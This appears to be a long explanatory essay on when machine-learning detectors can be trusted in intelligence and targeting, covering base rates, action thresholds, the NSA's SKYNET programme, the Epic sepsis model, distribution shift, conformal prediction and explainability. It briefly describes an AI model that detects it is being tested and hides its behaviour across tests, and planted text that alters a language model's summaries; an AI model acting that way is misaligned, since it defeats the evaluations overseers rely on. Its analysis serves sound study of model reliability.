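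One remedy is to cut false alarms. For half the flags to be right in the population of 10 million, the detector would have to flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000, a tenth of its present rate. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the detector would then miss some targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* models a system that flags people who show a certain number of suspicious coincidences. As the required number rises, the system flags far fewer innocent people very quickly. Once that number exceeds what a typical target shows, the system also flags fewer targets, and the share of flags that are correct may level off.

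Searching fewer people is often easier. If other information narrows the 10 million to 2,000 candidates, half of them real targets, a flag is right 99.9 percent of the time. But the innocent people on such a list probably resemble targets more than the general public does, so a false alarm rate measured on the public may understate how often they are flagged.

### The threshold for acting

How high the chance must be depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Call the cost of a wrongful act F and the cost of a miss M, and let p be the probability that the target is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it goes wrong only when the target is not real. Holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

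p > F/(F + M)

If a wrongful act and a miss are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a probability of 50 percent. The threshold rises to 50/51, or about 98 percent, if a wrongful act is fifty times as bad as a miss, and falls to about 2 percent if a miss is fifty times as bad as a wrongful act.

This is why the same flag can be good enough as a lead but far too weak to act on. A flag that is right 9 percent of the time justifies any step for which failing to act on a correct flag would do more than about ten times as much harm as acting on a false one. Looking at another photograph easily meets that condition, but a missile strike falls far short of it.

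The threshold also shows how much testing an agency would need before it could strike on flags alone. For 98 percent of flags to be right in the population of 10 million, the detector could wrongly flag only about 20 people, or two in a million. To show that the false alarm rate was that low, the agency would have to run the detector on around 1.5 million innocent people without a false alarm.

The case for relying on an output depends on whether acting now is better than waiting for a person to review it, not just better than doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the output is right, F the loss from a wrongful act, and C the loss from a review, including the analyst's time and any harm from the delay. Assume, generously, that the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Acting at once is then better than waiting only if (1 − p) × F is less than C, or p > 1 − C/F. If the loss from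 a review is a twentieth of the loss from a miss, and the loss from a wrongful act is fifty times the loss from a miss, the threshold for acting rises from 98 to 99.9 percent. The flag that is right 99.9 percent of the time only just reaches it. With the same losses, a case is not worth reviewing if p is below 5 percent, and cases between the two thresholds should go to a person. A model that hands these cases over is said to abstain. Real reviewers make mistakes, which lowers the upper threshold somewhat. Still, when the loss from a review is small compared with the loss from a wrongful act, very few detectors are accurate enough to justify skipping the review.

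When a ship's crew has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, waiting for a review has the same result as a miss, so the threshold drops back to F/(F + M). If a miss could sink the ship, the threshold may be very low. This is consistent with Whitworth's view that full autonomy probably suits defensive operations better than offensive ones. But F, the harm from a false alarm, can be larger than it looks. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

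Putting the most pessimistic error rate into the formula as a precaution can lead to a worse decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn of this in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and advise using all the available information about the rate. Suppose the detector has raised no false alarms in 1,000 checks on innocent people. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent for its false alarm rate, while the agency's best estimate, from experience with similar detectors, is 0.1 percent. In the large population, a flag is right 9 percent of the time with the best estimate and 3 percent with the upper bound. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a mistake, the threshold for acting is just under 5 percent, so an agency using the upper bound would ignore a flag that it ought to follow up. The upper bound is still useful for judging what a test has established.

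Setting F and M is a judgement about values, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and can't be derived from the data. Analysts, ministers and the people living under the drones would presumably choose very different numbers. The law may also forbid an act that the formula would permit. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* notes that the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual rejected any such legal presumption. The department revised the manual in 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither the protocol nor the revised manual gives a percentage for how much doubt is enough.

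### What a second source adds

A flag that falls short of the threshold can still reach it with evidence from a second source. Suppose that source, perhaps an informant network, implicates 80 percent of targets and 4 percent of innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 20. The detector flagged 10,989 people, of whom 990 are targets and 9,999 are innocent. The network will implicate 792 of those targets and about 400 of those innocent people. A person implicated by both sources therefore has a 66 percent chance of being a target, up from 9 percent with the detector alone.

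That result requires the detector's and the network's errors to be independent, so that the network implicates only 4 percent of the innocent people the detector has already flagged. Those people are not a random selection of the public. If the detector flags people who travel often between certain cities, and the informants are suspicious of the same travellers, the network will implicate far more than 4 percent of them.

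| Share of the detector's false flags that the second source also implicates | Chance that a person implicated by both is a target |
|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 66% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% (fully shared errors) | 9% |

In the last row, the second source implicates innocent and guilty people at the same rate, so its report adds no evidence, even though a file with two matching reports would look stronger than a file with one. Kaur makes a similar point about tests. A procedure that succeeds 90 percent of the time against unsafe models provides no evidence if it succeeds just as often against safe ones.

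Adding sources does not help if they all depend on the same thing. Kaur considers an AI model that detects it is being tested and adopts a single strategy throughout. However many tests are run, together they can reveal only what that strategy allows. The same problem arises with two image classifiers trained on the same mislabelled photographs, or two agencies relying on the same intercepted call.

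An agency can measure the overlap by checking how many of the detector's known false flags the second source also implicates, which again requires verified cases. Without them, the chance that a flag confirmed by a second source is correct could be anywhere from 9 to 66 percent in this example. Even with fully independent errors, two extra sources of this strength would raise the probability to 97.5 percent, just below the 98 percent threshold.

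### SKYNET

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, has tried a detector of this kind on a real population. The programme, SKYNET, searched Pakistani mobile phone records for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains twenty slides about it, dated 5 June 2012 and leaked by Edward Snowden. Unusually, they give actual error rates.

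The analysts started from seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities belonging to known couriers. They wanted to find others who "behave similarly" among roughly 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. They described each selector by 80 features of travel and phone use. According to The Intercept (2015), the behaviours of interest included frequent SIM swapping, overnight trips and receiving calls without making any.

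To test a model, the analysts held back one courier pair at a time, trained the model on the rest, and looked at whether it could pick the missing pair out from 100,000 random selectors. They set the threshold so that it missed half the couriers. The NSA results, with the number of false flags each would imply across 55 million selectors, were:

| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Implied false flags |
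|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier, all features | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on the known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| The same, with extra examples from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 4,400 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. For the extra examples, the analysts took phones from reports containing the word "courier" and kept those whose travel looked interesting. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the figure of 99,000, but the better model lowers it to 4,400.

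Both rates are less certain than they appear. The test used seven courier pairs, so its miss rate of about 50 percent is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 percent. The false alarm rate of 0.008 percent rests on eight false alarms among 100,000 selectors, so chance alone could put the number of false flags across Pakistan anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700. The analysts also assumed that everyone in the random sample was innocent. If the 55 million selectors included 1,000 couriers, about two would have been in the sample, and flagging them would have been counted as a false alarm.

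Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the better model would have found 500 of them but also flagged 4,400 other people, so about 10 percent of the people it flagged would have been couriers. For the model with the 0.18 percent false-positive rate, the figure is 0.5 percent. If there were only 100 couriers, the figure for the better model would be about 1 percent.

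The slides suggest that the analysts worked from the top of the ranking. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were already "tasked", or under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and they probably were if the aim was to find leads. But the overlap is weaker evidence that the 21 were couriers. If the agency had begun watching some of them because of their travel and contacts, the model was partly reproducing the agency's earlier suspicions, including its errors.

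The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, so his phone might well have moved like a courier's. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept, and gives his number in a US database of terrorism suspects. The Intercept notes that this number suggests the government already had a file on him before SKYNET scored him. His reporting could explain why both the file and the score marked him as a suspect.

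Commentators disagree about how the NSA used such scores. In 2016 Ars Technica suggested in a headline that the programme might be killing thousands of innocent people. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, called the headline sensational and preferred a reply in The Guardian, where Martin Robbins questioned whether anyone had chosen targets this way. An expert consulted by SC Magazine thought that the random forest was a good method, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The NSA declined to tell The Intercept how it used the information. The findings are described as preliminary in the slides.

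The US cannot have struck everyone the detector would have flagged. By outside counts, American drones killed a total of roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people in Pakistan, far fewer than 99,000. A score could still have contributed to some of the strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people said.

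Zaidan sued, claiming that SKYNET had put him on the "Kill List", an informal name for the people the government had approved for killing or capture. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list but dismissed his claim as speculation. He had not alleged that the US had attacked anyone on that list. The judge was also not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database must be on the Kill List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018). The judge let a fellow journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed with part of his case, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021 for lack of standing (Klehm, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*, 2021). Neither court determined what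 the NSA did with the scores.

Just Security considers it more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources used by the analysts and commanders who chose targets. That would be much safer than striking on a score alone, provided the errors in the other sources were independent of errors in the score. An analyst who checked Zaidan's score against his contacts and travel would have found plenty of support for it, but all of that evidence would also have been consistent with his being a journalist.

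## When a measured error rate no longer applies

An error rate depends on both the model and the cases, so it can change when the cases do. Suppose an agency tests a launcher detector on images that are 90 percent desert and 10 percent snow. The detector gets 4 percent of the desert images and 40 percent of the snow images wrong, for an overall error rate of 7.6 percent. The agency then uses it on a northern border in January, where 80 percent of the images show snow. The error rate rises to about 33 percent, even though the model hasn't changed and its outputs look the same on the screen.

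Relying on an output without interpreting it requires, among other things, that the model was tested on cases like the present one. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a model's test and the cases it now receives, can mean that this requirement is no longer met. Here the agency had tested both kinds of terrain, so it could have predicted the higher error rate by weighting the results differently. It could not have done this for terrain that was missing from the test.

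### New places, seasons and sensors

Light, weather, ground cover and cameras all vary in overhead imagery. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) looks for weak spots in vehicle detectors by testing them on 5,453 artificial aerial images, which cover 304 combinations of scene, season and weather. The study tested three detector designs trained on three collections of real images. The detectors repeatedly performed poorly on urban and industrial scenes, and they showed similar weaknesses on real images. Adding about 2,000 real images of each weak scene type to the training data raised a standard accuracy score by up to 13 percent. An agency can therefore repair some gaps with fairly little extra data, provided its tests include the relevant conditions.

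Shift can make a model's stated confidence less reliable as well as reduce its accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, the part of an image model that turns a picture into numbers for a simpler classifier to sort. Some had been trained on satellite and aerial imagery, others on everyday photographs. On two collections of clean colour images, both groups were well calibrated, with an average gap of about 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Under the third grade of simulated cloud, overconfidence widened the gap to 25 points for the models trained on everyday photographs and 44 points for those trained on overhead imagery.

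The encoders' ranking on clean images also did little to predict their ranking under that much cloud or similar damage. The researchers classified these shifts as mild, since the places and sensors stayed the same. They simulated the damage and trained only a small final part of each model, so the exact figures may not carry over to an agency's detectors. But buyers would have trouble finding better figures. Lehmann and colleagues found no reported measure of calibration in 152 papers presenting models of this kind.

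### A changed base rate

A change in how common the target is can make a model's probabilities wrong even if its miss and false alarm rates stay the same. Suppose a detector is calibrated on test tiles, 10 percent of which contain a launcher, and is then used on a quieter border where only 1 percent do. The prior odds of a launcher fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. For a tile scored 0.7, the odds fall by the same factor, from 7:3 to 7:33, so the probability of a launcher is 17.5 percent, although the screen still shows 0.7.

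The correction takes one line of arithmetic, but it requires the new base rate and assumes that launchers and empty tiles each look as they did before. At the start of a war, analysts may not know the new base rate because crews are driving launchers out of their shelters, and the launchers may look different because crews are also covering them up.

### Shortcuts and the Epic sepsis model

A model can do well in a test by learning a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the test data but is not what the user cares about. For example, a vehicle detector that has learned to find tyre tracks will fail when a unit parks on concrete. There is a well-documented case from hospital medicine, although it also involved problems other than a shortcut.

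Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of medical records software, released a model that repeatedly scored each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

In a 2021 paper, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied data for building it. They reviewed 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7 percent) involved sepsis. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). About 12 percent of the flagged patients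 had sepsis.

Singh attributes the gap at least partly to how Epic defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. His team used definitions closer to those of federal health agencies. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had studied a question of less use to hospitals. The published error rate was therefore a poor guide whether or not Michigan's patients were unusual.

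According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the study had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a hospital study that linked the tool to fewer deaths. The first objection is fairly weak, because the threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. The second deserves more weight, because a flag that is right one time in eight may still be a useful lead. A later before-and-after study at a single centre also found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis once staff used the score for screening, though its design could not rule out other causes.

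Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed the shortcut more clearly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, which examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
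| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment or testing for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of stays, so a flag in the bottom row carried practically no information. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, also suspects that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' own suspicions (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). A doctor who fears sepsis orders a blood culture or antibiotics, and the record then contains a strong clue. The overlap between SKYNET's top scores and phones already under surveillance raises a similar doubt.

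Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It beat the old version at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, and did almost as well on scores from before clinicians appeared to suspect sepsis, which suggests that Epic largely fixed the shortcut. But only 13 to 26 percent of flags were right, and the cut-off needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases than it intended, even with the same product and local retraining.

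Two other studies of the second version show how much a measured rate depends on what researchers count. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. Sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026, preprint), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local retraining. Counting the highest relevant score for each hospital stay gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what a ward nurse would face, gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

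Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the older version, despite the evidence against it.

### Equally accurate models that diverge

Suppose one launcher detector has learned to recognise the vehicle's shape and another tyre tracks. If every launcher in the test left tracks, both get the same result, and the agency has no way to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. The data and the test do not determine which of several rules the model has learned, and those rules may give different answers on new cases.

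In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) saw models diverge in this way as they aged. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waits, flight delays and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for later dates. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year before its errors began to climb, while a simple linear model remained accurate. Even the random numbers used to start the training could affect how a model aged.

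Performance declined over time in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset that Vela and colleagues tested. That figure applies only to those combinations, none of which involved images or text. A fixed model has the same expected error on any two days if its cases come from the same distribution, so something about the cases must have changed. Vela and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data. But they had picked records without abrupt changes, and the experiment does show that the change can be hard to see in a graph of the thing being predicted.

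### Outputs that steer collection

A model's outputs can also influence which cases it receives next. Suppose two valleys contain equal numbers of hidden launchers, and a satellite pass over either valley finds one 30 percent of the time. By chance, an agency starts with 60 passes over the eastern valley and 40 over the western one, and records 18 finds in the east and 12 in the west. A model trained on these finds estimates that 60 percent of the activity is in the east. If the agency divides next month's 100 passes in that proportion, it can expect 18 and 12 finds again. Every find is real, so checking the finds would reveal no error, but dividing each valley's finds by its number of passes would show that the valleys are equally active.

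Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, expects feedback loops in systems that choose reports for analysts to read. If the system treats clicks as a sign of value, it will offer more of what analysts already click on. Because analysts also help decide what to collect, the bias can spread from what they read to what is collected. Stray compares this with an account by Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, of the period before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Policymakers repeatedly asked about certain threats, the agencies concentrated on those, and the resulting number of reports made the threats look larger.

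Stray's evidence comes mostly from simulations of commercial recommendation systems, and he acknowledges that causal evidence from real platforms is scarce. An agency can still easily reduce the risk by reserving some satellite passes for places chosen at random, though it will find less in the short run.

### Opponents who choose the cases

Unlike the weather, an opponent can deliberately exploit a detector's weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of the launchers in a test, and those are exactly the launchers covered with one kind of netting. An opponent who discovers this can use that netting on every launcher and raise the miss rate to 100 percent. The test average is then almost irrelevant, because the result depends on the worst case the opponent can find and afford.

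Decoys raise the false alarm rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 tiles, the detector raised 67 flags, 18 of them correct. If the opponent puts dummy launchers in 50 of the empty tiles that raised no flag, and the detector flags 45 of them, the total rises to 112 flags, of which only 16 percent are correct. The 5 percent false alarm rate was measured on ordinary empty tiles, so it does not apply to tiles with decoys.

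Planted text can cause similar errors in the output of a language model that sorts or summarises reports. An opponent might spread one false story through several outlets so that it looks independently corroborated, or add wording to a document to alter the model's summary of it.

People fall for deception too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy landing craft, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing would come near Calais. An opponent may have only a vague idea of which model an agency uses, and convincing decoys cost money. But an agency may run the same model on images of every airfield in a country, so a trick that works at one could work at all of them at once. When camouflage succeeds, the agency records the image tile as empty and has no reason to look again, so the error goes unnoticed.

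### Checks and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to compare a random sample of current outputs with the truth. Suppose an agency verifies 50 outputs a week and investigates whenever it finds at least six errors. If the true error rate is still 5 percent, chance alone will trigger an investigation about one week in 26. If the rate has risen to 20 percent, the agency has a 95 percent chance of noticing in the first week. Like other small tests, this check reveals little about rare errors.

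A sample used to check the error rate must include cases the model did not flag, and someone must be able to establish the correct answers by a method that would not repeat the model's errors. The result describes past cases, so it is useful only if future cases are similar. Dutta and colleagues made a comparable check before deployment, running the sepsis model for more than five months without showing clinicians its scores, and detected no decline in performance. Stray proposes that analysts regularly rate a sample of machine outputs against existing standards for intelligence reports, though he leaves open who would do this.

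Novelty detection needs no verified answers. A second program compares each new input with the training data and flags any that look unusual. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three freely available tools for this and found trade-offs between how well they detected shift and how fast they ran, which matters on a small drone.

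The method can fail because harmful changes are not always visible in the input and visible changes are not always harmful. Some models that Vela and colleagues tested stayed accurate while their data drifted. Lehmann and colleagues found that the internal representations of the satellite-trained models moved relatively little under simulated damage, even though the representations lost just as much useful information. A novelty detector that monitors those representations might therefore fail to detect this loss. A novelty detector might also miss a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar.

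A model can also abstain when its confidence is low. Chow's rule applies the threshold given earlier for skipping a review, 1 − C/F, to the probability the model assigns to its top answer. If an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the model should answer when that probability is at least 95 percent and otherwise abstain.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are accurate for the cases at hand. Suppose the model gives 0.97 to a batch of snow images but is right about only 60 percent of them. It will answer them all, and the expected loss will be eight times that of handing them to a person. Lehmann and colleagues observed this failure under the heaviest simulated cloud, where the models still answered nearly every case although their average accuracy fell to 15 percent. Two common corrections, rescaling the confidence and combining several models, did not solve the problem. A third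 correction roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

A fixed rule for when to ignore a model's output doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but someone has to take over the cases it excludes. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second sepsis model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases began while that advice applied.

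### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. It does not need calibrated probabilities. The common "split" version has three steps:

1. Take n verified cases that played no part in training. Give each a score that is higher the worse the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
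2. Choose a tolerated error rate, α. Let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score. (If k exceeds n, the set must include every label.)
3. For a new case, score each possible label in the same way and return all those with a score of at most q.

The guarantee is:

probability that the set contains the true label ≥ 1 − α

A measured error rate applies to a new case if the n verified cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores, apart from ties. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this symmetry disappears when the new case comes from a different distribution.

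Suppose an agency has nine verified summer images of vehicles and tolerates an error rate of 20 percent, so k is 8. The table gives the scores of the true labels for these images and for ten winter images that the agency verifies later.

| Images | Scores of the true labels, in order |
|---|---|
| Nine from summer | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, **0.65**, 0.80 |
| Ten from winter | 0.15, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

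The eighth summer score is 0.65, so the set includes every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.35. For a new summer image that the model scores as 0.50 launcher, 0.40 fuel truck and 0.10 bus, the set is "launcher or fuel truck". An analyst can then look for evidence that distinguishes the two. Over many repetitions of the whole procedure in summer, the sets contain the true label at least 80 percent of the time. In winter, only four of the ten true labels score 0.65 or less, so the same procedure produces sets that contain the true label 40 percent of the time, though the product may still carry the 80 percent figure.

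Even without any shift, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 90 percent of the images show trucks and 10 percent show launchers, the sets could contain the correct label for 85 percent of the trucks and only 35 percent of the launchers and still reach 80 percent overall.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls violations of exchangeability "all too common", and statisticians have developed several methods for handling them. The method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. It requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, which an agency can make from a large number of unverified images. It also assumes that a given image is as likely to show a real launcher as it was before, and an opponent can make that false by putting decoys where real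 launchers stood. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues allow for gradual drift by giving recent cases more weight, and show that this loses much less of the guarantee than the standard method does.

For large and unknown shifts, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to online methods, which adjust the prediction sets as the true answers come in. These methods guarantee only that the sets will contain the true answer at the target rate on average over the whole stream of cases. A warning system could meet that standard over several quiet years and still fail in the week before an attack.

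## Whether trust requires an explanation of the output

A measured error rate is an average. An analyst with one flag on the screen wants to know whether that flag is right, and it seems natural to ask how the model arrived at it. Many people go further and hold that nobody should act on a model's output in a high-stakes case without an explanation. Their argument has three premises:

1. A decision-maker needs grounds for believing the particular output, and not just for trusting the model in general.
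2. A test record gives only general grounds.
3. An explanation gives particular ones.

Few dispute that a test record shows only how a model performs in general, but people disagree about whether a decision-maker needs anything more and whether an explanation would provide it.

### The case for a tested record

People who would trust a model on its track record often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Patients had good reason to take both drugs because they helped. A convincing explanation can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, when people understand causes poorly, a test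 of whether something works is better evidence than an explanation of why it should. A hospital that picks a less accurate model because doctors can interpret it would therefore miss disease that the better model would have found.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general version. They call a process epistemically opaque to someone who cannot access and check every step that justifies its result. A large computer simulation has too many steps for any human to check, so if justified belief required checking them all, nobody could justifiably believe its results. Their alternative, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good cup of espresso from a reliable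 machine makes a good next cup more likely, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek argue that the user needs grounds for calling the process reliable, in addition to a good run of results. They give four: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world; agreement among models built in different ways; a history of successes and failures; and expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself. These grounds must themselves be reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this regress ends.

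The argument was developed for simulations, and some of it applies poorly to machine learning. A programmer can check an epidemic simulation's code against its stated assumptions about how people meet and infect one another, but a launcher detector has no such assumptions to check. Agreement between two detectors is also weak support unless their errors are independent. Trust in a detector therefore rests mainly on its test record, and is justified only to the extent that the record is large and resembles the present case. The comparison with drugs slightly overstates how well a past record predicts a detector's performance. Aspirin that worked last year will probably work this year because bodies change slowly and nobody redesigns them to defeat it, whereas an adversary may alter its launchers to evade detection.

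### The case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) wants to replace black boxes with interpretable models, whose workings a person can read directly, rather than explain the black boxes better. Black boxes are models that are too complicated for anyone to follow or that a company keeps secret.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that a model consisting of three if-then rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter 1 percent of them wrongly, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake, and few judges would be able to tell. (A defendant may also have a legal right to reasons, but that is a separate matter from whether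 the score is accurate.)

COMPAS scores don't reflect how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges are supposed to combine the score with what they know of the crime, which is hard if they don't know what the score already includes. This may be her best argument as it applies to intelligence work, because analysts nearly always have information that the model lacks. Suppose an agent reports that an air force is planning an exercise. An analyst who can't tell whether a model's warning score already reflects that report may count it twice or leave it out.

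Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a case that both sides cite, in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had learned this because hospitals were sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered those patients. The researchers preferred a readable model, in which they could correct the effect of asthma, to a more accurate neural network.

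Those who defend relying on a model's track record reply that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs care, a different question on which nobody had tested it. That is true, but somebody had to notice that the two questions differed, and they could do so because the rule was readable. A list of inputs might have exposed a similar problem in the first Epic sepsis model by showing that it drew on signs of treatment. So an explanation can be valuable to the people who test a model, even if its daily users never see one.

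How much accuracy people give up for a readable model depends on the data. Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms she compared differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data, and her team gained more by reading the models and correcting the data. But her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. She concedes that deep learning has large advantages for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. A readable model is therefore a real option for a risk score but a more doubtful one for satellite imagery.

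### What the common methods deliver

Agencies that keep their black boxes can add an explanation afterwards. One popular method, SHAP, divides a model's output among the features of the case, using a formula from game theory for sharing out what a team has earned. Suppose a launcher detector looks at only two features, the vehicle's shape and the tyre tracks around it, and gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

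| What the model is given | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| Shape only | 0.40 |
| Tracks only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Adding the shape first raises the probability by 0.30, and adding it after the tracks raises it by 0.40, so the shape's share is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives the tracks 0.45. The two shares add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The tracks contributed more than the vehicle's shape, which is useful for an agency to know before it uses the detector on paved bases, where vehicles may leave no tracks.

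The two middle rows are hard to obtain. A neural network can't analyse half an image as it would a full one, according to the Smith Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Explainable AI in Academia and Industry*. The software therefore fills the gap with generated values, runs the model many times and averages the results. The shares depend on those values. For example, if the software puts fuel trucks where the launcher stood, and the tracks-only figure rises to 0.70 while the others stay the same, the shape's share falls to 0.25 and the tracks' share rises to 0.55.

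LIME, another widely used method, makes slightly altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the model's outputs near that case. The formula may not hold for other cases.

Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model perfectly would be the model. An explanation can also match the outputs while relying on different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so the formula could have used race even if COMPAS did not. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the heat maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for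 "transverse flute" in the same photograph look essentially the same.

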